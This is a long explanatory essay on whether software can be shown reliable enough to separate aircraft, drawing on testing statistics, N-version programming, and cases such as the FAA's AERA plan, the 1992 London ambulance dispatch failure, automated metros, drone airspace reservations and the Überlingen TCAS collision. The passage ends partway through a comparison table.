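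According to Littlewood and Strigini, progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. Programmers remove those early, then each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. In one command and control system, the estimated time between failures rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. Data from some large systems showed that about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A program can contain many such faults and still pass any test that its makers have time to run.

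Computers are much faster than they were in 1993, and a simulator can run many copies of a sector at many times normal speed. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that this makes very long tests feasible. But the results are then only as reliable as the simulator and the method for deciding which answers are correct. If a simulator of LaGuardia had given every fire truck a transponder, a billion simulated hours would never have produced the merged radar returns that kept the alert from working.

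The argument is weaker for systems that make few decisions. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with one input a day, each taking a tenth of a second to test, could show a failure probability of one in a billion over ten hours with about 16 months of testing. At ten inputs a second, it would take more than a million years. Flow management requires less frequent decisions than separation, which is a reason to automate it first. But a single flow decision can involve a day's weather and hundreds of flights, and checking it would take far longer than a tenth of a second, so testing would take longer than this comparison suggests.

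### Would a second, independent program help?

Engineers who can't make one component reliable enough often install several. In N-version programming, which dates from the 1970s, separate teams each write a program to the same specification, and the system uses the majority output. As with the layers of checks in the previous section, the gain in reliability depends on how independent the programs' failures are.

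*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, and the researchers ran each version on a million inputs. The average version failed on 0.07% of the inputs, or about 1 in 1,400. If the failures had been independent, a vote among three average versions would have been wrong on only about 1 in 680,000. But the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts, and the researchers rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) describes the individual versions as extremely reliable, so poor programming doesn't explain the result.

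Shared mistakes are part of the explanation. The other part, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others. If one program fails on an input, that input is probably hard, so another program is more likely to fail on it too, even if the two teams never met. Hard inputs affect the arithmetic here much as bad nights did in the previous section.

Littlewood and Strigini read this and similar experiments as evidence that a backup version helps, though much less than it would if versions failed independently. Butler and Finelli point out that such experiments could never confirm independence at the failure rates that matter here. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, they will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often, a century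 of testing would probably still reveal no joint failure.

Cost used to limit the method, because three versions cost about three times as much as one. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and that people have begun experimenting with many versions again. More versions would not make hard inputs any easier. If one model wrote them all, they would probably also share more mistakes than versions written by 27 human programmers, though this is an untested guess.

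For air traffic control, this suggests choosing a backup that does a different, easier job using different data. A second program that solves the same conflicts using the same radar picture is likely to perform poorly in the same traffic as the first.

### What else can count as evidence?

Nobody approves a program on test results alone. Its makers may have built similar systems before, and other engineers may have inspected the code. Assessors must decide how much confidence this evidence should add. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, argue that claims about dependability will inevitably be uncertain, that expert judgement will still play a part, and that engineers should treat their confidence in these claims formally. Their work helped lead to conservative Bayesian inference, in which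 experts state only the beliefs they can defend and the calculation assumes the worst case consistent with those beliefs.

For example, suppose that experts are 90% confident that a program contains no fault capable of causing an accident, and say nothing about how often it would fail if they are wrong. The least favourable possibility is a failure rate just above the target, since a program much worse than that would soon give itself away. After *t* hours without an accident, the confidence that the program meets a target *p* is at least

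0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × e^(−*pt*))

For EUROCONTROL's target, this confidence reaches 95% after about 48 million flight hours, a quarter of what testing alone would require. If the experts had started at 50% confidence, they would have needed 190 million hours, almost as many as with testing alone, and if they had started at 95%, they would have needed no testing.

So the method shows how much of the conclusion comes from the experts' initial opinion, and somebody has to justify that opinion. A good record with similar programs would help. Under a simple rule that Littlewood and Strigini use, an observer who starts with no opinion and sees *n* successes in *n* projects should put the chance of success next time at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). It takes eight successes to reach 90%. All eight programs would have to be comparable to the new one and known to be free of dangerous faults, but it is very hard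 to know that a program has no such faults.

Formal proof can justify more confidence for small programs, because it can establish that code meets its specification for every possible input, including those no tester thought of. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini cautioned that proofs can contain errors, and that a proof applies to a description of the world, so it cannot protect against an aircraft missing from the program's data. By 2011 they thought the tools had improved, but complained that nobody was recording how often "proved" properties turned out to be false.

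Proof is most useful when the proven part has a simple job. For example, a large program could separate the aircraft while a small checker blocks any clearance that would bring two of them too close. Suppose the large program issues a dangerous clearance once in 10,000 conflicts, and engineers put the chance that the checker has any fault at 1%. Even if a faulty checker missed every dangerous clearance, the chance of one getting through in a given conflict would be at most 1/10,000 × 1/100, or one in a million. Multiplying is valid here despite Knight and Leveson's result, because a faultless checker doesn't fail on hard inputs either. The engineers still need separate grounds for the two estimates, and the checker needs reliable data on the aircraft's positions.

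Standards bodies have mostly chosen instead to prescribe stricter working practices for more critical software. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level but also notes that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Good practices probably reduce faults, but Littlewood and Strigini found it astonishing that users of the standard still could not agree on what failure rate to claim for a program built by its rules.

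### Have human controllers ever met these targets?

No regulator has ever required a human controller to work 193 million hours without a mistake, so it may seem unfair to require this of software.

This is a good objection to holding one program to the target for the whole service. EUROCONTROL derived that target from the record of a whole system, where pilots, colleagues and equipment caught many of the controllers' mistakes before anyone was hurt. A controller working without those checks would surely do much worse, and a program that operates with them should get credit for them too, as in the worked example above.

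But unlike new software, the human-run system has decades of service in which people counted the accidents. Its failures are also spread among many controllers, who have different habits and make mistakes at different times. Copies of a program all have the same faults, and the right traffic pattern could trigger one of them in many sectors on the same afternoon. Littlewood and Strigini give robotic surgery as a case where human errors are known to be so frequent that even a moderately dependable machine might reduce the risk. Air traffic control has much less room for that kind of improvement.

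A fairer comparison would test the software and the controllers with the same checks in place and count incidents, which are far more common than accidents. EUROCONTROL's second most severe class includes cases in which aircraft come within half the minimum separation and neither the crew nor the controller is fully in control. The joint scheme mentioned earlier allows events in its second class 1,000 times as often as accidents. Applying that ratio to EUROCONTROL's target would allow 1.55 × 10⁻⁵ events per flight hour. Testing for that rate would take about 193,000 flight hours, or less than a week in 100 sectors.

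The factor of 1,000 is only an assumption about how often a serious incident turns into an accident, and the ratio could be different for software. Software might have fewer incidents than people do but recover from a smaller share of them. When EUROCONTROL set its target in 2001, it left the limits for all the less severe classes blank because it did not yet have enough consistent incident data.

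Counting losses of separation alone would be a poor measure of safety, because a head-on pair seconds from collision would count the same as a slow overtaking with minutes to spare. CANSO's *Air Navigation Safety Performance* (2026), a paper from the industry body for air navigation providers, argues for measures based on risk, such as the time left before a conflict, in addition to compliance with minimum separation. A comparison between software and controllers would need similar measures, because otherwise a program could look good by avoiding many harmless losses while causing a few dangerous ones.

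Regulators could also accept a less demanding target at first and tighten it as they gain experience. Littlewood and Strigini favour saying openly that this is a political decision about acceptable risk, rather than overstating the technical evidence to justify it. Starting in a few quiet sectors limits the harm. If those sectors had 100,000 flight hours a year between them, even ten times EUROCONTROL's accident rate would mean only one accident in about 65 years. But it would take 193 accident-free years there to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate was no higher than ten times EUROCONTROL's.

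## What happened where software took over from human coordinators?

No country has handed the separation of airliners to software. The FAA planned to do so in the 1980s but cut the project back before the software had controlled any traffic. Ambulance services, railways and drone companies have gone further. One of their systems collapsed within two days, while others have run for decades. This section compares what people used to do in each case, what the software took over, what happened, and what safe state was available when something went wrong.

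### The FAA's plan for automated control

En route controllers have time to discuss only a few flights with neighbouring controllers, so they keep whole streams of traffic apart with standing restrictions. The FAA's *The AERA Concept* (1981) reports that flights from New York to Washington had until recently been limited to 16,000 or 17,000 feet, well below the 24,000 to 26,000 feet that suited them, so they burned 7–8% more fuel. The FAA estimated that without the restriction on one airway in the Northeast, aircraft would have conflicted with the traffic above them only 1% of the time.

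AERA, originally short for Automated En Route Air Traffic Control, would have dealt with that 1% case by case. The software would predict each flight's path 10 to 30 minutes ahead, find conflicts, and resolve them with the smallest changes to the flight plans. It would then send the clearances to the aircraft, by data link or synthetic voice, and check the pilots' acknowledgements. The controller would become the "manager of AERA", who could step in at any point and would be responsible for the complex situations that algorithms handle badly.

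The idea behind AERA 3, the most ambitious version, predates the 1981 controllers' strike. The FAA's concept paper is from March of that year, and controllers walked out in August. IFATCA's *Back To The Future* instead dates AERA 3 to the aftermath of the strike, when President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 controllers. The strike may well have made automation more attractive.

An aircraft can't reach a safe state by stopping in mid-air, and the planners did not expect controllers to restore order quickly enough if a whole centre failed. The paper therefore proposed "backup clearances". For each aircraft, the system would continually calculate a clearance that would be safe if the centre failed at that moment, and store it at radio sites elsewhere. After a failure, those sites would transmit the clearances automatically. An aircraft with a clear path into the next centre's airspace would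 carry on. One that might meet other traffic would circle where it was or, if there was no room, fly to a holding area. Controllers at other facilities would then guide the waiting aircraft out, if necessary with only a radio and the list of clearances.

The FAA's preliminary analysis suggested that about half the aircraft in the failed centre's airspace could leave without help. If there were 100 aircraft, the backup controllers would have to bring out the other 50. Each would have at least 45 minutes of reserve fuel, so the controllers would have to bring out one every 54 seconds. That would be hard work for one controller but feasible for several.

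The FAA aimed for less than one outage per centre every 20 years. With 20 centres on the mainland, that could still mean nearly one a year somewhere. The planners chose not to protect against two neighbouring centres failing together because they thought this too unlikely to justify the expense. That judgement is reasonable for fires and power cuts, but less so for software, because centres running the same programs would share the same faults.

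### Why the FAA never found out whether it worked

AERA needed new computers, which the FAA planned to get from the Advanced Automation System, a replacement for the computers and workstations at en route centres, approach control facilities and towers. Dillingham (1998) described the project's history to Congress in *Air Traffic Control*, on behalf of the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. In 1983 the FAA estimated that the system would cost $2.5 billion and be ready in 1996. When it gave IBM the development contract in 1988, the estimate was $4.8 billion, with completion in 1998. By 1994 the estimate was as much as $7.6 billion, with completion as late as 2003. The FAA had spent about $2.6 billion when it cut the project back that year. GAO calculated that $1.1 billion of this had produced something useful and $1.5 billion was wasted.

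In an earlier GAO statement to Congress, *Advanced Automation System*, Li (1994) blamed an overambitious plan, weak oversight of IBM and the FAA's indecision about what it wanted. The agency still had not decided, for example, what the electronic version of controllers' paper flight strips should look like. In March 1994 the new en route workstations had almost 2,100 open problem reports, and IBM ranked roughly 800 of them as high priority or worse. In one informal test, the software ran for 49 hours on 62 consoles, but the contract required it to run continuously on 210.

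The limit of 3 seconds' downtime a year, which Littlewood and Strigini had singled out, contributed to the trouble. Equipment already in service was allowed up to 2 hours a year, so the FAA was asking for a 2,400-fold improvement. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Advance Automation System* (1998) reports that IBM tried to meet the requirement with a very complicated design, and that by 1994 programmers had needed to rewrite each line of the workstation software once on average. The FAA relaxed the limit to 5 minutes a year for the systems that followed.

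Nelson (2024), in *AERA 3 and the NAS Plan*, disputes the common criticism that the FAA tried to change everything at once. He worked on the project at MITRE, the research organisation that developed AERA, and points out that modernising any complex system means coordinating many parts. His team's analysis in the 1980s found that fuel savings and other benefits to airspace users would outweigh the cost, even though the team expected the cost to be much higher than the FAA's estimate. But the benefits would have gone mainly to the airlines, while the FAA paid. Nelson blames Congress for the cancellation, although GAO describes the restructuring as the FAA's decision.

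He has a point about the plan for AERA itself, which an FAA overview from the period divides into six packages to be developed one after another. But the FAA had reserved the full version of AERA for the last segment of the computer project, so the gradual part depended on a very large replacement succeeding first.

Very little of AERA reached controllers. By 2011, Nelson knew of only one function in service, a probe that checks a flight plan for conflicts and leaves the decision to people. AERA is therefore good evidence of how hard such a system was to specify and build, but not of whether it would have kept aircraft apart.

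### What came after AERA?

Research on the idea continued. In 2006 Heinz Erzberger of NASA published an algorithm that resolves conflicts much as a controller does, by trying one manoeuvre after another. It picks a manoeuvre that controllers would normally use for the type of conflict, such as two cruising aircraft or one cruising and one descending. It then calculates the complete path the aircraft would fly and checks it for conflicts with other aircraft. If it finds one, it tries the next manoeuvre. If several manoeuvres work, it can choose the one that causes the least delay.

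Erzberger designed this for a system that would send the new paths directly to suitably equipped aircraft, without a controller approving each one. A separate, simpler program would watch for conflicts only a few minutes away, in case the main one failed or missed something. This resembles the large program with a small checker described in the previous section. NASA tested the approach extensively in simulation, but the FAA has not put it in charge of live traffic.

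The closest current project is ARGOS, at EUROCONTROL's control centre in Maastricht (MUAC), which controls high-altitude traffic over Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and north-west Germany. The centre handled 1,829,242 flights in 2025 (EUROCONTROL, 2026). EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet* says that the centre's existing tools only detect conflicts, while ARGOS is meant to help resolve them too. A MUAC presentation lists fully automated separation in "basic" situations as an objective, with software supporting controllers in complex ones.

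ARGOS seems to be at the prototype stage. In July 2026 EUROCONTROL signed a contract worth about €510,000 for a programmer, which it announced in *Provision of Time-based support for ARGOS PROTO JavaScript Programmer for MUAC* (2026). MUAC also plans to recruit more than 100 student controllers over the coming years, according to ATC Network's *EUROCONTROL MUAC reports strong performance in 2025*. This evidence is indirect, but EUROCONTROL would probably not train so many people if it expected software to take over soon.

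### London's ambulances, October 1992

Ambulance dispatch is similar to air traffic control, except that it has no equivalent of separation. People track many vehicles, decide where each should go, and direct them by radio. In London, staff wrote each emergency call on a paper form, found the address on a map, and passed the form to an allocator, who chose an ambulance. A dispatcher then contacted the crew. The allocators relied partly on what they knew about the crews, the roads and the habits of each station.

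The London Ambulance Service bought a system that would record calls, track vehicles, choose an ambulance for each call and send the job to a terminal in its cab. The service had used parts of the system earlier in 1992, with paper as a backup. On 26 October it rearranged the control room and switched the whole city to the full system, with no paper backup.

According to the independent inquiry's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (South West Thames Regional Health Authority, 1993), the software needed almost perfect information about where each ambulance was and whether it was free. It did not get this information because radio messages failed to arrive, the tracking equipment made errors, and crews sometimes pressed the wrong button or none at all.

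Suppose a crew has just left a patient at hospital, but their message that they are free gets lost. The software still lists the ambulance as busy, so when a call comes in from two streets away, it sends a different ambulance from four miles off. That ambulance is then missing from its own area, so the next patient there also has to wait for one from further away, and the mistakes keep spreading.

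The software issued a warning whenever it detected a problem, such as a crew that had not acknowledged a job. As warnings accumulated, the system slowed down and older warnings scrolled off the screen before staff could deal with them. Dealing with warnings left staff less time to correct vehicle positions, which led to more bad allocations and more warnings. Frustrated crews took different vehicles from the ones assigned to them or went to different calls, which made the software's records even less accurate.

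Callers were part of the loop too, because people whose ambulance doesn't come call again. The inquiry attributed the increase in calls that day mostly to these repeat calls and to duplicates that the system had failed to match, although Tech Monitor reported at the time that the failure followed an influx of 600 emergency calls on top of the usual 2,300. If a fraction *r* of all calls leads to another call, then *N* emergencies produce *N*/(1 − *r*) calls, so an *r* of just 0.21 turns 2,300 calls into about 2,900. The failure could therefore have caused the entire increase, even if London had no more emergencies than on any other Monday.

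*Report prompts resignation of ambulance boss* (Watts, 1993) described calls that disappeared or went to an answering machine, and several ambulances arriving at the same incident. Union representatives claimed that patients had died because of the delays, but the inquiry did not make that finding.

On the afternoon of 27 October, staff went back to choosing ambulances themselves but still used the computers to take calls. This worked reasonably well until the early hours of 4 November, when the system slowed down and then froze. A programmer's change three weeks earlier had introduced a fault that used up a little memory each time the system sent out a vehicle, and the memory had run out. The standby computer did not take over, and the control room returned to paper.

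In October the software mostly worked as its designers intended, but it had bad data and was running under conditions they had not allowed for. Each component might have passed a test on its own. The November fault was an ordinary programming error, and it did less harm because by then people were making the decisions and still remembered how to work on paper.

Virginia Bottomley, the health secretary, told Parliament that the inquiry had found failures on all sides, according to Hansard (1993). Don Page, who led the inquiry, criticised the rushed timetable, the lack of training and managers' refusal to listen to staff, in an interview summarised in Learning on Screen's *Don Page on the London Ambulance computer crash* (1993). He wanted such systems to be introduced in stages. The service more or less did this with a simpler replacement from 1996. Computers have dispatched London's ambulances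 since then, with some problems, including an outage on New Year's Day 2017.

### Trains that drive themselves

Trains are much easier to automate, because they run on fixed tracks and can stop. A train at 55 mph that brakes at 1 metre per second squared stops in about 25 seconds and 300 metres. If each train has at least that much empty track ahead, it can respond to almost any problem by braking.

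Railways usually divide the work between two systems. Automatic train protection detects where trains are, sets a safe speed for each one, and applies the brakes if a train exceeds it. Automatic train operation drives the train, accelerating, following the permitted speed, and stopping at the platform. How well it drives doesn't affect safety, provided that the protection system always works. On many metros a member of staff sits in the cab to close the doors and deal with problems, but fully driverless lines need no staff on board.

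Lille has had a driverless metro since 1983 and Vancouver since 1985, and many other cities have followed. Serious accidents on these lines have been rare, but in June 2019 a driverless train in Yokohama left a terminus in the wrong direction and hit the buffers, injuring more than a dozen people. A broken wire had prevented the command to change direction from reaching the motors, and the control system had no check to detect this.

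Some of that good record is probably due to the lines themselves rather than the software. Cities mostly choose driverless operation for new lines, which have fenced tracks, modern signals and often doors along the platform edge. Even with drivers, these lines would probably be safer than old ones. A fair comparison would use similar lines of the same age, some with drivers and some without.

### Washington: withdrawn in 2009, restored in 2025

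The Washington Metro opened in 1976 with automatic train operation and an operator in the cab. On 22 June 2009, an automatically driven Red Line train hit a stationary train near Fort Totten station. Nine people died, including the operator of the moving train, and 80 were injured, according to The GW Hatchet's *Metro expands weekend hours automatic train operation* (2025).

Railway Age's *WMATA Restores ATO to All Lines* quotes the NTSB's finding of a "loss of train detection" in the train control system. The driving software was not the cause. Metro detected trains by sending a signal through each section of track. A train's wheels connect the two rails and keep the signal from reaching the receiver, so no signal means that the section is occupied. This design is sensible because a dead transmitter or a broken rail also makes the section look occupied, and trains stop. But at Fort Totten,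 faulty equipment generated a stray signal, which the receiver treated as the real one. The system therefore failed to detect the stationary train and signalled to the next train that the track ahead was clear. The operator of that train applied the emergency brake when the stationary train came into view, but too late to prevent the collision.

Metro then went back to manual driving on every line. Operators paid more attention, but the train detection still needed repair, and manually driven trains also relied on it for their speed limits. The agency had to deal with the track equipment separately. Automatic operation did not return for more than 15 years.

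Automatic train operation came back in stages, starting with the Red Line on 15 December 2024. The new problem was station overruns, in which a train stops too far along the platform. Between December and April there were about 220 on the Red Line, compared with 144 on the entire network in 2023. In April 2025 the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission, the independent regulator, recommended against extending automatic operation to other lines.

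Randy Clarke, Metro's general manager, argued that overruns were a matter of reliability, not safety. According to his figures, reported in WTOP's *Metro gets approval to expand automation to Green and Yellow Lines* (2025), the Red Line had 30 overruns in April, which he described as 99.99% reliability, and no automatic train had passed a red signal since December. Clarke had a case, since an overrun of a few feet is mostly a nuisance, and 30 was fewer than the average of about 50 a month implied by the earlier total. But frequent overruns also mean that a train's braking or its measurement of position is less accurate than intended, and a regulator has good reason to want to know why.

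The commission gave its approval on 20 May, after Metro had met its conditions, according to the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *Meeting Minutes for 6 10 2025* (2025). The Yellow and Green Lines switched to automatic operation on 23 May and the remaining three lines on 15 June. Operators still take over in bad weather, when trains in both directions share one track, and when people are working on the line. After the approval, an inspector checked that control centre staff were following the rules on when to use automatic operation, according to the commission's *Single Tracking Automatic Train Operation Inspection* (2025).

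### Drones that reserve their airspace

Small delivery drones mostly fly below the traffic that controllers manage, and there will never be enough controllers to talk to them all. The software therefore replaces the human observers who watched the sky along the route, and the rule that a pilot must be able to see the drone, more than it replaces a controller.

Drone companies usually reserve airspace before take-off. Each company uses a traffic management service, its own or another firm's, and the services exchange plans over the internet as described in a technical standard that ASTM International published in 2021. For a six-minute flight of 5.4 kilometres at 15 metres a second, the service divides the route into blocks, each with boundaries, a range of heights, and a start and end time. It checks a shared index to find which other services have flights nearby, then gets the details of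 those flights from those services. If none of the blocks overlap with another flight's in both space and time, it registers the plan.

If two flight plans overlap, the one that arrived first normally stands, and the service that sent the later one must change it. That service can delay the flight, move it higher or lower, or reroute it. A higher-priority flight, such as a medical emergency, can claim space that is already reserved, and the service that loses the space must plan again.

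Two services may try to reserve the same space at almost the same moment, each having just checked that it was free. To prevent this conflict, the index gives every registered plan a code that changes whenever the plan does. A service can register a new plan only if it sends the current codes of all the plans nearby, which proves that it has the latest version of each. The slower service won't have the code for the other's plan, so the index rejects its registration and it has to check again, without anyone having to judge which flight matters more or make a phone call.

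Dividing the route into blocks saves a lot of airspace. If the drone reserved its entire route for the entire flight, a second drone that needed to cross might have to wait six minutes. With six one-minute blocks, and 15 seconds of margin before and after each, it would wait at most 90 seconds. Smaller margins would let more drones through, but each drone would have to follow its plan more closely.

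In 2024 the FAA gave two delivery companies, Wing and Zipline, individual approvals to share airspace near Dallas using such services. General US rules are still pending. In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, which would allow routine flights beyond the pilot's sight, and Part 146, under which it would certify the companies that provide the traffic services. Unmanned Airspace's *Parts 108 and 146* describes connection to a certified provider as mandatory, but NBAA (2025), an association of business aircraft operators, notes that companies could provide the service for themselves if they obtained the same approval.

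Harrison (2026), *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, reports that the FAA sent the final Part 108 rule to the White House for review on 10 July 2026. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* gives the legal deadline as 7 December. A transport department official quoted in FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* said the final version would be very close to the published proposal, and that some of the delay came from trying not to tie the rules to today's technology.

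Reservations separate drones only from other drones with reservations, not from crop dusters, police helicopters or hang gliders. Under the proposal, drones would have to give way to crewed aircraft that broadcast their position. Drones would have priority over crewed aircraft that do not, except near airports, in the busiest controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (Ray, 2026) reports objections that the arrangement is confusing and that requiring crewed aircraft to give way is impractical. The second objection is stronger, because a pilot without broadcasting equipment may also have no equipment for detecting drones, and a small drone is very hard to see from a moving cockpit.

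Europe's system, U-space, is stricter. EU rules that have applied since January 2023 require an authorisation for each drone flight in U-space airspace, and requests of equal priority are handled in order of arrival. Crewed aircraft that enter without being under air traffic control must make themselves electronically visible. The rules apply only where a national government has designated such airspace, so Europe has common rules, but they are taking effect one area at a time.

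### Which conditions made the difference?

Four conditions seem likely to matter: an environment closed to outsiders, traffic that cooperates, a safe way to stop, and gradual introduction.

| | Closed environment | Cooperative traffic | Safe way to stop | Gradual introduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AERA (planned) | No, because of weather | Mostly | Holding, until fuel runs low | In steps, after one huge computer replacement |
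| London ambulances, 1992 | No | No | None, because calls keep coming | No, the last step covered the whole city |
| Driverless metros | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually on new lines |
| Washington Metro, 2024–25 | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Line by line, with operators on board |
| Delivery drones | No | Only some of it | Usually, by hovering or landing | By company and area |

The two extremes fit the pattern well. Driverless metros meet all four conditions and have a good record, while the London system met none and failed almost at once. But we can't tell how much each condition contributed, because there are so few cases and the metros meet all four.

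The 2009 collision also suggests a fifth condition, that a system with a safe state must be able to detect when it is needed. Metro's trains could stop, but the system didn't stop this one because its data showed an empty track. London's software sent ambulances from the wrong places because its location data was wrong, and the alert at LaGuardia did not sound because the radar had merged the trucks. The FAA's planners recognised this need in 1981, when they required AERA to detect its own failures before any aircraft was in danger. That is much easier when a computer has stopped than when it is still running but producing wrong results.

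Gradual introduction helps with some kinds of failure more than others. In Washington it exposed the overruns on one line, where every cab had an operator, before they could affect the other five lines. London would surely have learned a great deal from a month in one district. But the Fort Totten fault appeared after 33 years of service, and no reasonable trial period would have revealed it.

High-altitude airspace is better suited to automation than London's streets were, because nearly every aircraft there has a flight plan and a transponder and follows instructions. But aircraft can't stop the way metro trains can. Holding is only a partial substitute, because the aircraft keep moving, burn fuel, and need a person or a system to keep them apart. Any plan to automate separation there would need its own version of the backup clearance, which the FAA designed on paper but never tried with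 real traffic.

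## Who should be obeyed when the machine and the controller disagree?

No software separates airliners on its own, but in the last half-minute before a possible collision, international rules already give the onboard collision avoidance system (TCAS) priority over the controller. If TCAS issues an instruction to climb, pilots are expected to climb, even if a controller has just told them to descend. Regulators made this priority clear only after one crew followed TCAS, another followed the controller, and their aircraft collided, killing 71 people.

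### How TCAS chooses a manoeuvre

TCAS sends a radio query to the transponders of nearby aircraft every five seconds, or every second if one of them may be a threat. Each reply contains the other aircraft's height. TCAS works out the distance from the time the reply takes to arrive, and gets a rough bearing from a directional antenna.

TCAS then divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate the time to closest approach. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a study of the Überlingen collision, gives the warning thresholds above 20,000 feet. If the aircraft are likely to pass too close vertically, TCAS issues a traffic advisory at 48 seconds, and a voice announces "traffic, traffic". The pilots should look for the other aircraft but not manoeuvre yet, because the display is too imprecise to steer by and the other crew would not know about the manoeuvre. At 35 seconds, TCAS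 issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb, climb", which the pilots should start to follow within five seconds.

*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes how TCAS selects an advisory in two steps. It first projects a standard climb and a standard descent, allowing five seconds for the pilots to react, and picks the direction that leaves more vertical space when the aircraft are closest. It then picks the gentlest manoeuvre in that direction that leaves enough space (400 feet in the example). A crew that is already climbing may only need to level off.

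If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate over a data link. The first unit to choose a direction sends its choice to the other, which must then choose the opposite one. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, the unit with the higher transponder address switches. The pilots and the controller take no part in this exchange.

The standard response to a TCAS advisory is a climb or descent of 1,500 feet a minute. With five seconds to react and about three more to reach that rate, an aircraft moves roughly 700 feet in the 35 seconds available. If two aircraft start at the same height and both comply, they should pass about 1,400 feet apart vertically. If the first advisory isn't working, TCAS can call for 2,500 feet a minute, and in some cases it can reverse the direction.

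### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

Late that evening, a Russian Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board was flying west over southern Germany, and a Boeing cargo jet with two pilots was flying north. Both were at 36,000 feet on crossing paths. The control centre in Zurich was responsible for that part of German airspace.

*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs the night of the Überlingen collision. Zurich had two controllers on the night shift, but one had gone to rest in a lounge. Managers had tolerated such breaks for years, and the practice later figured in prosecutions. The other was working two screens and two radio frequencies, much as the local controller at LaGuardia would in 2026.

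Technicians were modifying the computer system that night. The radar still worked, but the controller did not realise that his screens would no longer show conflict alerts. The technicians had also switched off the main telephone lines to neighbouring centres, and the backup phone system had a fault. When a delayed airliner approached the airport at Friedrichshafen, he tried several times to phone the airport and stopped watching the other two aircraft.

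The conflict alert at the neighbouring centre in Karlsruhe went off at 21:33:24, about two minutes before the collision. A controller there tried eleven times to phone Zurich and could not get through. The Zurich controller needed to order a normal descent by 21:33:49 to keep the two aircraft properly separated, but he gave the order a minute after that.

| Time (UTC) | Seconds left | Tupolev | Boeing | Zurich controller |
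|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | 50 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory | Occupied with the delayed airliner |
| 21:34:49 | 43 | Captain orders a descent before the call ends | | Begins telling the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 ft |
| 21:34:56 | 36 | Starts down; TCAS advisory to climb | TCAS advisory to descend; captain complies | Finishes the instruction |
| 21:35:03 | 29 | Keeps descending | Descending | Repeats the instruction |
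| 21:35:10 | 22 | | TCAS advisory to descend faster | |
| 21:35:13 | 19 | Captain looks to the right | | Reports traffic on the Tupolev's right; it is on the left |
| 21:35:19 | 13 | | Reports a "TCAS descent" by radio | Does not hear, because the delayed airliner is calling on the other frequency |
| 21:35:24 | 8 | TCAS advisory to climb faster | | |
| 21:35:32 | 0 | Collision at 34,890 ft | Collision at 34,890 ft | |

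The Tupolev's copilot, who had no official duties on this flight, pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb. The captain replied, "He is guiding us down." The controller's second call then cut the discussion short. The BFU believes the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not already told them to descend.

TCAS did not reverse its advisories to match the Tupolev's descent. For a reversal, the aircraft newly told to climb had to be more than 100 feet above the other already, and these two descended at almost the same altitude. A version published in 2008 allows reversals in more cases where both aircraft are climbing or descending together.

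### Which instruction did the rules favour?

The Tupolev's operating manual described controllers' instructions and looking out of the window as the most important means of avoiding a collision, and TCAS as an additional instrument. But it also prohibited manoeuvres contrary to a TCAS advisory. ICAO's procedures for pilots left them free to use their "best judgement", while a warning against contrary manoeuvres appeared in an annex of mostly technical specifications. The Boeing's operator more clearly told its crews never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction to an advisory.

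The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup", which caused part of the confusion. People normally turn to a backup when the main system is missing, but the Tupolev's controller was there and speaking urgently. In 1992 an American pilots' union had told Congress that it wanted a system "of last resort" that pilots would obey without question. On that view, an advisory is a sign that normal separation has failed, so a late instruction from the controller deserves less weight.

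The Tupolev's pilots also had little chance to discover the problem in training. They had studied TCAS in a classroom and practised with the equipment in a parked aircraft, but not in a simulator. According to their airline, they had never faced a TCAS event in flight.

The same combination had nearly caused a much larger disaster 17 months earlier. On 31 January 2001, a controller in Tokyo responded to a conflict alert by trying to tell a DC-10 to descend, but used the flight number of a climbing Boeing 747 with more than 400 people on board. The 747's crew began to descend, received a TCAS advisory to climb, and kept descending. The DC-10 was descending too, as its own TCAS had advised. The crews could see each other's aircraft, and the 747's pilots dived steeply to pass underneath. Nine people on the 747 were seriously injured.

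Japanese investigators prepared recommendations to ICAO that stressed always following the advisory, but did not issue them until a few weeks after Überlingen. According to the FAA, ICAO proposed stronger wording in October 2002, adopted it the following March, and brought it into effect on 27 November 2003. Pilots were to follow a resolution advisory and not manoeuvre against it, and airlines had to cover TCAS use in their operations manuals. In May 2004 the German investigators were still asking ICAO to make its documents consistent.

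### The case for a fixed order

The controller's instruction at Überlingen came late, but the BFU concluded that it would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted, because the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet. TCAS would also have prevented the collision if both crews had followed it. The table gives rough estimates of the vertical distance between the aircraft at the crossing point. The estimates use the standard response for TCAS and the Tupolev's actual descent for the controller's instruction.

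| | Boeing follows TCAS and descends | Boeing stays level, as the controller expects |
|---|---|---|
| **Tupolev follows TCAS and climbs** | 1,400 ft | 700 ft |
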